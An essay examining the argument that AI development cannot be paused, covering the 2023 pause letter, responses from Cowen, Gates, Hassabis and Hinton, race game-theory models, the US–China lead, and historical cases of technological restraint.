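# The objection that AI progress cannot be stopped

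## The argument and the people who made it

The inevitability objection is the argument that AI development will continue whatever anyone proposes, so calling for a pause is pointless. People who make it usually point to commercial incentives and to competition between countries, especially the United States and China. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued against it in a December 2022 essay. The objection reached many more people in the spring of 2023, as a reply to an open letter.

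### The letter of March 2023

The letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, was dated 22 March 2023 and drew public attention a week later. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

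In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested using compute, the computing power that goes into a training run, to decide which runs the pause would cover. All other AI research could go on. The institute said the request concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

By then, the institute said, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The total later passed 31,000. Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI among the signatories. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from his research institute, Mila. The heads of the leading laboratories,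 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, declined to sign.

No pause followed. The day after the launch, Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded. A year later, Aguirre (2024), of the institute, conceded in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre could point to new regulation over the same twelve months (an American executive order on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act), but none of it limited the training of larger models.

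This record only partly supports the inevitability objection. It shows that competing companies turned down a voluntary request that carried no penalty. Governments never tried the moratorium that the signatories had named as the fallback, so the episode doesn't show what a law could do.

### What the objectors were objecting to

The signatories had asked for a pause, a temporary stop to training systems above some level of capability. Some people wanted only a slowdown, which lowers the rate of progress without stopping it. Amodei has asked for a slowdown since September 2026, under the name "pacing", as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported. Others wanted to go much further than a pause and called for a halt, which has no fixed end date. A ban on building a given kind of system counts as a halt.

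In the week of the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt. The blogger Zvi reported in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that Yudkowsky was glad others were signing the letter but would not sign it himself, because he thought six months was woefully insufficient. In September 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger similarly told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that a slowdown would not be enough.

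These differences matter because an argument can defeat one proposal without applying to the others. It is much easier to believe that the world will never give up AI for good than that a handful of companies cannot delay their next training run by six months. Zvi expected a six-month pause to slow progress very little, since the laboratories could keep gathering data and refining their methods throughout, but he supported it as practice in cooperating.

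Objectors also mixed feasibility claims, about whether anyone could bring about a pause, with desirability claims, about whether a pause would be good if it happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a later debate among specialists, covers the two questions separately, starting with feasibility. The inevitability objection rests on feasibility claims alone, but almost everyone who raised it in 2023 also made desirability claims.

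### Cowen, Gates and Hassabis

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote the essay most closely associated with the objection, and he wrote it before the letter was news. Upcarta's index entry, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), gives the original title and the date, 27 March. Cowen thought upheaval was inevitable. Cowen (2023) argued that Americans had lived for decades in a bubble of national dominance and slow technological change, and that the bubble would burst whatever they did about AI. There was therefore no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. If the country did nothing, it would face the turbulence anyway and "quite possibly get nothing in return", so he thought it better to "take the plunge".

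That advice assumes people have a choice, because nobody needs to argue a country out of something it cannot do. The essay does contain one plain claim about feasibility. Cowen did not think "any international cooperation options are on the table", and his evidence was that governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. Those are fair examples of how badly states cooperate in general, but none is specific to AI. An editor of the *Free Press*, not Cowen, wrote the flat statement that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", as a summary of Cowen's view when the site republished the essay in May.

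Cowen addressed the letter directly a week after his essay, in a Bloomberg column of 3 April, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). He argued that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage American national security and drive talent out of leading companies, while accomplishing very little. In a further extract, posted on his blog Marginal Revolution as *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he asked what allies such as Israel or Japan would do if the United States paused, and suggested that more countries might build such models as a result. He also thought that a six-month suspension would hurt small firms and entrench large ones. Another columnist, in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, quoted him asking who could say that Chinese companies would pause if American ones did.

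Most of Cowen's argument is about whether a pause would be desirable, and one of his worries is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI progress cannot be stopped. He feared that politicians might extend the delay indefinitely, which they could do only if governments were able to impose a pause and keep it in force, at least at home.

Gates first commented on the letter on Monday 3 April, in an interview with Reuters. "I don't really understand who they're saying could stop," he told Rigby (2023), and he asked whether every country in the world would agree to stop, "and why to stop". The first two points are about feasibility, but the third is about desirability, as is his remark in the same interview that the technology clearly had "huge benefits".

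Gates was more definite in an ABC interview published on 8 May. *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as saying that to pause only the "good guys" was "probably hurting yourself". That may well be true, but the signatories had asked for a pause by every key developer. His point counts against them only if such a pause was unachievable. He had doubted in April that it could be achieved, but gave no reason. The Future of Life Institute had also replied to this kind of worry. It believed that the companies would themselves like to pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. It also thought six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

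Hassabis said in a later interview that he had not signed because a moratorium would need the whole world to take part, including China, and he asked, "Who would have monitored it?" He also thought a pause "could actually have made things worse". He imagined a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres kept improving. When it ended, a gifted programmer at home would have the power of a present-day data centre, and safety would depend on "random actors" instead of a few leaders who knew one another.

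This is the most carefully worked out of the arguments against the letter that claim a pause would be undesirable, but it depends on the pause lasting ten years. Zvi took the danger of such a hardware build-up seriously for long pauses but did not think it applied to a six-month one. The argument also assumes that governments would freeze model training but not chip production. Hassabis called the race "insane" but said that only a few leading actors were in it. That is a reason for hope, because an agreement among a few parties who know each other is much easier to imagine than one among everybody.

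### Hinton, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton is the hardest of the four to place. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and in early May 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google, partly so that he could speak freely about the dangers. At a conference that week he made the objection himself, saying that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it. "You can't stop Google [from] competing with Microsoft," he said, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He thought it was "just inevitable" that someone would develop the technology under capitalism, or with countries such as the United States and China in competition.

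He told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", according to Daniel (2023) in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. Bove reports that he told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China would not, and that it was "very hard to verify" what anyone was doing. He applied the same reasoning to his own career, saying he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

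He was less consistent about whether stopping was desirable. He had just told *The New York Times* that companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could control the result, which comes close to what the signatories wanted. Yet on 5 May he wrote on Twitter that the possible benefits were so great that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety. He also did not rule out cooperation. At the conference, he said that everyone would lose if AI took over, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it".

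By February 2024 Hinton's position had hardened, and he rejected even a slowdown. He told a conference in Toronto on 9 February that he had not signed because slowing down would not solve the problem (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*). In IT World Canada's longer account, *The world according to Hinton*, he called slowing down "not feasible" and also "not the main point", which was to work out how to make AI systems benevolent. He said there was too much money in going fast, and offered as proof OpenAI, where the arrangements had favoured safety entirely "and profits still won". He presumably meant November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. That is good evidence about one company's board, but it tells us little about what a government could enforce. Hinton himself seems to have thought that governments could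 enforce something, because in the same talk he urged them to stop companies from releasing their large models openly.

Then, in October 2025, he signed a call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It proposes "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outthinks humans at nearly every cognitive task. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* gives the two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed Hinton among the initial signatories, and more than 134,000 people have now signed. Stuart Russell, who also signed it and co-wrote a standard AI textbook, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense".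 In The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But it would still halt work on one kind of system, with no fixed end date, until the conditions were met.

Hinton went further in 2026. On Australian radio in September, he called Amodei's plea for a slower pace sensible and said it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than humans before anyone knew how to control them (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*). In October he joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). By November he was saying that humanity might turn out to have been better off never developing AI (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

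Hinton still does not think that AI as a whole can stop. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a 6 October podcast interview, reports that he dismissed the choice between racing ahead and stopping outright as unrealistic, since some companies and countries would slow down and others would not. In the same interview, he gave Amodei's plan an A, and Amodei an A+ for the courage to propose it.

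He thought a general halt was unrealistic in 2023 and still does. Signing the superintelligence statement does not contradict that, because a person can call for a prohibition without predicting it, and this one would leave most AI alone. He has changed his mind about a slowdown. In 2024 he considered it neither feasible nor the point, but in 2026 he gave a plan for one top marks while still expecting some companies and countries to refuse. He has also changed his mind about whether asking is worthwhile. In 2023 he withheld his signature because others would not stop, and he no longer treats that as a reason to stay silent.

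### The argument in steps

None of the four men set the objection out in full. Put together from what they said, it runs like this:

1. Each leading company and state gains by continuing, whatever the others do.
2. The world does not give up technologies this valuable.
3. Companies and states cannot reach and check an agreement that would change this.
4. So nobody will halt AI.
5. So calling for a pause is pointless.

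| Step | Cowen | Gates | Hinton, 2023–24 | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gain from continuing | For the United States, with China as rival | Only where others continue | Asserted, for companies and states | Unstated |
| 2. Valuable technologies stay | Unstated | Unstated | For AI only | Unstated |
| 3. No agreement | Asserted: states will not cooperate | Raised as a question | Asserted: very hard to verify | Raised as a question |
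| 4. No halt | Close to it: "We already have taken the plunge" | Unstated | Asserted | Unstated |
| 5. No point in asking | A delay would achieve little and do harm | A pause would not solve the problem | His reason for not signing | Six months would not help |

Only Hinton came close to asserting the whole chain. Nobody defended the second step as a claim about history. Hinton said that AI's medical benefits and profits made it hard to stop, which is a claim about AI. Cowen wrote that people were right to go ahead with fire and the printing press, which is a judgement about whether they should have. The *Free Press* editor, who grouped AI with fire, the printing press, the car and the internet, came closest to saying that such technologies never stop.

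Even if the first four steps hold, the move to the fifth is weak. Someone can accept the fourth step, that no one will halt AI, and still think a six-month delay or a slower pace is achievable, so the fourth step is not enough reason to dismiss a pause. The fifth step also rests on the assumption that a call for a pause is worth making only if the pause follows. Zvi supported the letter for a different reason. He wrote that the biggest barrier to coordination is often "having no faith in others that might ...", and a public request is one way for people to find out who else would be willing.

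## Whether competition compels everyone to continue

The first step of the argument, that everyone gains by continuing, is easiest to see with companies. If one laboratory stopped training new models while its rivals carried on, its product would soon be worse than theirs. Its customers would switch, its best researchers would leave to work on better models elsewhere, and its investors would leave too. Hinton made this point briefly in his remark about Google and Microsoft.

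A state has more to lose by stopping. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that AI will shape the military balance and that a government can deploy a new hacking or targeting capability within weeks. Anthropic also expects the best models to speed up work on chips, weapons and the next models. On this view, a state that stops gives its rival a growing lead.

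Some of the best evidence that companies feel this pressure comes from Max Tegmark, a critic of the race and the MIT professor who helped lead the campaign for the 2023 letter. Six months after the letter, he said that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by the competition. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He compared the companies to drivers speeding through fog towards a cliff because there was a lot of money just past the edge. In March 2026, he was still saying that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives" (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026).

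Executives may have told a campaigner what he wanted to hear, but in July 2026 some of them said something similar in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety had signed a joint statement. It asked for government help to build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

So probably no leading company will stop alone. But at least some of these people would apparently like the option of stopping together, so the problem is partly one of coordination.

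### An illustration with two developers

In an example with invented numbers, two developers each choose to race or to stop. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5 on average. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that reduces each developer's payoff by L, whichever of them caused it. The probability of catastrophe is q if one developer races and p if both do, so each developer's expected payoff falls by q × L or p × L.

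| What a developer gets if | L = 0 | L = 20, p = q = 0.3 | L = 20, q = 0.3, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| it races and the other stops | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| it stops and the other races | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| both race | 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 5 − 12 = −7 |

With no risk of catastrophe, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. A developer that races gets 10 instead of 6 if the other stops, and 5 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 5, though each would have got 6 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation the objectors describe.

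When L is 20 and both probabilities are 0.3, a developer should stop if the other stops (for a payoff of 6 rather than 4) and race if the other races (−1 rather than −6). This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is the best choice for anyone who expects the other side to cooperate. A developer should stop if it thinks the chance that the other will stop is above five in seven, or about 71%. Below that, it should race, even though it would much prefer that both stop.

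If a second racer doubles the danger, so that p is 0.6, stopping is better whatever the rival does. Stopping gives a developer 6 rather than 4 if the rival stops, and −6 rather than −7 if the rival races. A developer with these beliefs has no reason to race, even if it is certain that its rival will.

The three cases have the same market and the same rival, and differ only in the risk. With these payoffs, racing against a developer that has stopped is worthwhile only if q × L is less than 4. Joining a rival that is already racing is worthwhile only if the extra danger, (p − q) × L, is less than 5. Whether competition compels everyone to continue therefore depends on what the competitors believe about the risk.

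The objection keeps some of its force because developers may disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible will race whatever its rival does. If the rival believes the stag-hunt numbers, it should then race too, despite its fears, so one confident developer can be enough to start a race among worried ones.

### Grace's race models

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, worked through similar games three months before the letter, beginning with an ordinary arms race. Each player can give up one unit to build weapons, and a player who ends the round with more weapons takes the other's ten units. A player who builds gains 9 units if the other doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other does, so both build.

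In her "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anyone builds. A player who expects the other to build still has no reason to do the same, because it would increase their loss from 10 to 11. Anyone who thinks that powerful AI means near-certain death is in this position, so a rival's programme gives them no reason to start their own.

As Grace says, few people are that pessimistic, so she added a game in which building brings a 50% chance of destruction. Building alone is worth −1, standing by while the other builds −10, and both building −6 each. Each player should copy the other, as in a stag hunt. With a chance of destruction below 45%, her payoffs would produce an ordinary arms race, and above 90% they would produce the suicide race. Grace says she made the payoffs up, so neither threshold is an estimate for real AI.

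Those figures might suggest that slowing down makes sense only for people who think disaster is quite likely. Grace's most interesting case points the other way. In a more detailed model, each developer divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and part of its safety work also helps its rival. She chose numbers that sound like a reason to race:

- An AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
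- The rival puts everything into capabilities.
- If the rival wins, there is a 5% chance that it spoils even a good outcome.
- A developer that puts everything into safety gives up its 50% chance of finishing first.
- Half of its safety work carries over to the rival.

The best choice in her model is still to put everything into safety. As a rough calculation, suppose half as much safety work halves both risks, and count only a fully good outcome as a success. If both developers race, the AI turns out well 86% of the time. The rival wins half of those cases and spoils a few of the ones it wins, which leaves about an 84% chance of success. If one developer does only safety work, the rival is certain to win, but the AI turns out well 93% of the time. The rival spoils 5% of those cases, which leaves about an 88% chance of success.

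Her two most important assumptions are that the rival will use the safety work at all and that a rival's victory would be nearly as good as one's own. By the same rough calculation, racing at full speed would be better if less than about 16% of the work carried over, or if the rival had more than a 14% chance of spoiling a good outcome. Someone who shares Anthropic's fear that the Chinese government would use AI for permanent repression would put that chance much higher than 5%. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious whether a developer in a race should go faster or slower.

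### Companies under one government

Grace was partly answering Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In a post (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), he considered whether people who fear AI should treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He worried that a shaming campaign would hurt "the companies most capable of feeling shame", by which he meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that more reckless companies, or China, would then develop advanced AI first.

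Grace replied that a victory for the careful developers is worth little unless they know how to make the technology safe. She also denied that asking for caution was hostile to AI researchers, since the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. She objected, too, to the word "we" in such arguments. She argued that if only fear of China stops the United States from passing laws, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

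Her first reply will persuade only people who think that even careful developers are far from a solution. If careful developers are somewhat more likely to succeed, it does matter who wins, and Alexander's worry about shaming is a good one. That worry applies equally to voluntary pledges, which restrain only the companies that make them, but not in the same way to a law, which binds a country's reckless companies along with its careful ones.

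In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes the case for law. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. Companies pursue profit, he argues, and regulation changes what is profitable by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. He is sceptical of Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who sit in banks. Karpf points out that governments require banks to have those supervisors, and without such a requirement he expects AI companies to capture their monitors. He also doesn't expect a chief executive's concern to be enough, because although Amodei's seemed genuine to him, Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public.

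If every laboratory in a country has to pass the same safety test before it trains or releases a larger model, none loses customers to a domestic rival by waiting. This answers most of the argument about companies. The executives who felt trapped would get the joint pause they told Tegmark they wanted.

Commercial pressure may also be weaker than the objectors assume. Grace complains that people treat any economic incentive as if it were infinitely strong, so that no finite penalty could matter. Customers also don't always punish restraint. Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon, though a few days of downloads can't show that a company could afford to stop training models.

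### Rival states and the American lead

The harder part of the premise is that national laws do not bind foreign rivals. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted this in his 2023 *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, where he wrote that the United States must beat China and that an international halt was unrealistic. He thought chips and algorithms were improving so fast that a rogue developer could soon overtake the main ones if they stopped.

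He still rejected Cowen's choice between "ongoing stasis" and taking the plunge. He thought the plunge was coming and that there was plenty to do about it. He proposed a large research effort on controlling AI. He also wanted laboratories to promise not to release a model that auditors found capable of catastrophic damage until it had passed safety checks. He had seen the same fatalism during Covid. By his account, the German health minister went in about two days from saying that the virus was nothing to worry about to saying that nothing could be done about it, and advised doing nothing in both cases.

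Aschenbrenner also pointed out that a country with a lead can pause and still finish first, as long as the pause is shorter than the lead. A country that is a year ahead, for example, can stop for several months. He thought the United States could do this only once, and wanted to save the pause for a moment when tests showed an imminent threat.

Most estimates compare the best closed models, which only their developers can run, with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap in hacking ability is larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October, based on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported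 a gap of four to seven months a few months earlier, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A single score can make the lead look even smaller. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one widely used index when it was released in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The true gap between the countries could be wider or narrower than any of these figures indicates, because Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April and reports that Chinese laboratories have also begun to keep their best models to themselves.

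If American companies alone paused for six months and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans would lose all or nearly all of a three-to-seven-month lead. Gates's worry about pausing only the "good guys" is reasonable in that case. But a delay of a month or two to finish safety tests would leave the United States ahead on all of these estimates except perhaps the single index.

Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly by training on the outputs of American models and evading American limits on chip exports. If so, an American pause would leave them with less to copy. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold, or a lead of one to two years. Alexander, who had worried in 2022 about slowing the careful developers,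 estimated in the 2025 essay that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training. That would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold, whereas selling advanced chips to China could cut it to about twofold. His estimate covers testing and disclosure, not a pause, but it shows that the race with China is a weak argument against modest rules.

Anthropic thinks tighter export controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. It has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but it also argues that a close race pressures companies to skip precautions and makes governments hesitate to require them. That is a good reason to want a lead, but a lead only gives a country extra time for safety if the country slows down at some point.

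It is also uncertain how much a state would lose by coming second. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander uses electricity as an example. Edison grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI turns out like that, the prize for racing alone is smaller. In the illustration above, if L is 20, cutting that prize from 10 to 7 would mean that a 5% risk of catastrophe is enough to cancel the gain from racing against a developer that has stopped. People who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world will reject the comparison with electricity. But a technology that powerful could also do enormous damage if its makers lost control of it, which raises L.

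A rival government has its own reasons to be careful. Tegmark told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party had cracked down on Chinese technology companies more than the United States had on American ones, because the party was terrified that one of them might build something that could overthrow it. That fear is a reason to control Chinese companies, but not necessarily to slow a programme that the party itself controls.

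Karpf's point about incentives applies to foreign developers only if they want something the regulating country can withhold. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman wants to use this kind of leverage through an American-led forum that certifies countries and companies and makes access to leading models and markets depend on compliance. A Chinese company that hopes to sell abroad might well comply, but a military laboratory that sells nothing would have much less to lose by refusing.

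## Whether the world gives up valuable technologies

The inevitability objection depends on some version of its second step, the claim that the world does not give up technologies this valuable. Without that claim, its critics can point to earlier cases of restraint, in which people decided not to develop or use a technology, or to do so more slowly, although it was technically possible and someone would have gained from it. If governments and scientists have often shown restraint, the objectors have to explain why AI would be different.

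### Grace's list

In her 2022 essay, Grace disputed the idea that technology follows a fixed path. She cited a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Grace replied that the world "barely pursues any technologies", because most of the machines people could build are useless. She argued that an AI that would probably destroy its makers is also useless, and that people might build it by mistake but no deep economic force pushes them to.

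Only readers who already think AI is very dangerous will accept that comparison. For everyone else, Grace listed technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics:

- medical research, including vaccine trials
- nuclear energy and fracking
- genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population) and some early genetic engineering
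- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- human cloning and the genetic modification of humans
- recreational drugs
- geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate
- research on human subjects

She had doubts about some entries, and wondered whether the weapons "just aren't useful".

Strep A is a bacterium that causes sore throats and can lead to fatal heart disease. She wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it killed 500,000 people a year. The number of deaths is about right. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 639,000.

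The ban on strep A vaccines is less clear-cut. In a Boston trial in the 1960s, two of 21 vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did. The trial had no control group, and all the children were siblings of rheumatic fever patients. Partly because of this trial, the FDA issued a rule in 1979 against strep A material in bacterial vaccines. The FDA's *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005) explains that the agency had meant the rule only for crude products already on sale, but that people had taken it to cover new, purified vaccines too. By that account, "banned" is too strong, but there was still a delay. According to *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, nobody reported a trial for 25 years, although *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* mentions studies from the 1970s in which a vaccine was up to 89% effective.

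This is good evidence for Grace's view that fairly small obstacles can delay valuable work. But the people who most need the vaccine live in poorer countries, so the commercial incentive was probably much weaker than one would expect from the death toll.

Her other example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Grace took the dates from a private conversation, but they fit the publication of Fleming's paper in 1929 and the Oxford team's first results in 1940. Penicillin shows that people may not pursue a technology even when its potential benefit is huge. It is weaker evidence about AI, because companies are already spending enormous sums to develop it.

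AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, later estimated what the world had given up in three cases. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have nevertheless prevented most of the research. Safety regulation made nuclear plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

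These sums are large enough to show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies. However, AI Impacts is unsure who could have collected the money. Most of the gains would have gone to the public. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited, whereas AI companies can charge for their products.

### Maas's longer list

Grace drew partly on a list by Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance. Maas says the list has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and that many need much more investigation. He discussed some of the cases in an essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars.

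Many of Maas's cases are military. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Other cases are civilian. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet, and people in England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, a mistake much like the one about strep A vaccines.

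Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is. The weapons that states built are well known, but abandoned projects get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. People who do learn of one tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that otherwise states would have raced to build it.

Maas is probably right about the bias, but his list can make restraint look more common than it is. He accepts that some projects ended because they looked too expensive or unworkable, and others because of political infighting, neither of which is restraint in the sense that matters here. He found only a few cases in which worries about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive, so most of his 160 candidates are not counterexamples.

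He also says that his study does not show that restraint over advanced AI is desirable, easy, or better than other strategies. Several conditions that helped restraint in the past are weaker or missing in AI. A single institution often controlled the work on technologies that were later abandoned. Their developers also often faced long and uncertain development with nothing to sell in the meantime, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.

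### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil.

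Treaties and alliances helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The United States also protected many of its allies, who then had less need for a bomb of their own. The system has sometimes failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb.

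The superpowers showed far less restraint. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China is building up its forces, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

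The superpowers did give up some activities, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 and nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967. The blogger Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, points out that the test ban only moved testing underground and did nothing to stop the arms race. The test ban is a better precedent for banning one dangerous activity than for stopping a whole technology.

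### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then prohibited its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The United States did not lose much by this, because it already had nuclear weapons and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Sharpe adds that nobody had a direct economic reason to want biological weapons.

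The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not settle the matter until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

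This is the most worrying precedent for anyone hoping for an AI agreement, because a major power broke its promise on a vast scale for nearly two decades. The norm against biological weapons has fared better than the treaty. No state now openly claims a right to have them, and even the Soviet government hid its programme instead of defending it.

### Human cloning and gene editing

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many people expected human clones to follow. Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that *WIRED* magazine spent the next five years presenting human cloning as the future. One of its contributors, Microsoft's chief technology officer Nathan Myhrvold, called the fear of clones a form of racism.

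No one has produced a confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning, but the only worldwide agreement is a non-binding United Nations declaration from 2005, and the United States has no federal law against it. Grace finds this case especially telling because countries held back without an explicit binding agreement, even though, in her view, genetic improvements could have made them more competitive. Safety helps explain their restraint, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and few doctors would accept such odds with human babies.

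Heritable gene editing, which makes changes that a child can pass on to its own children, has a similar patchwork of national rules. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm against it in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. His case shows that one determined scientist can break a rule before anyone notices. China's response also counts against the assumption that it will always pursue what other countries forbid.

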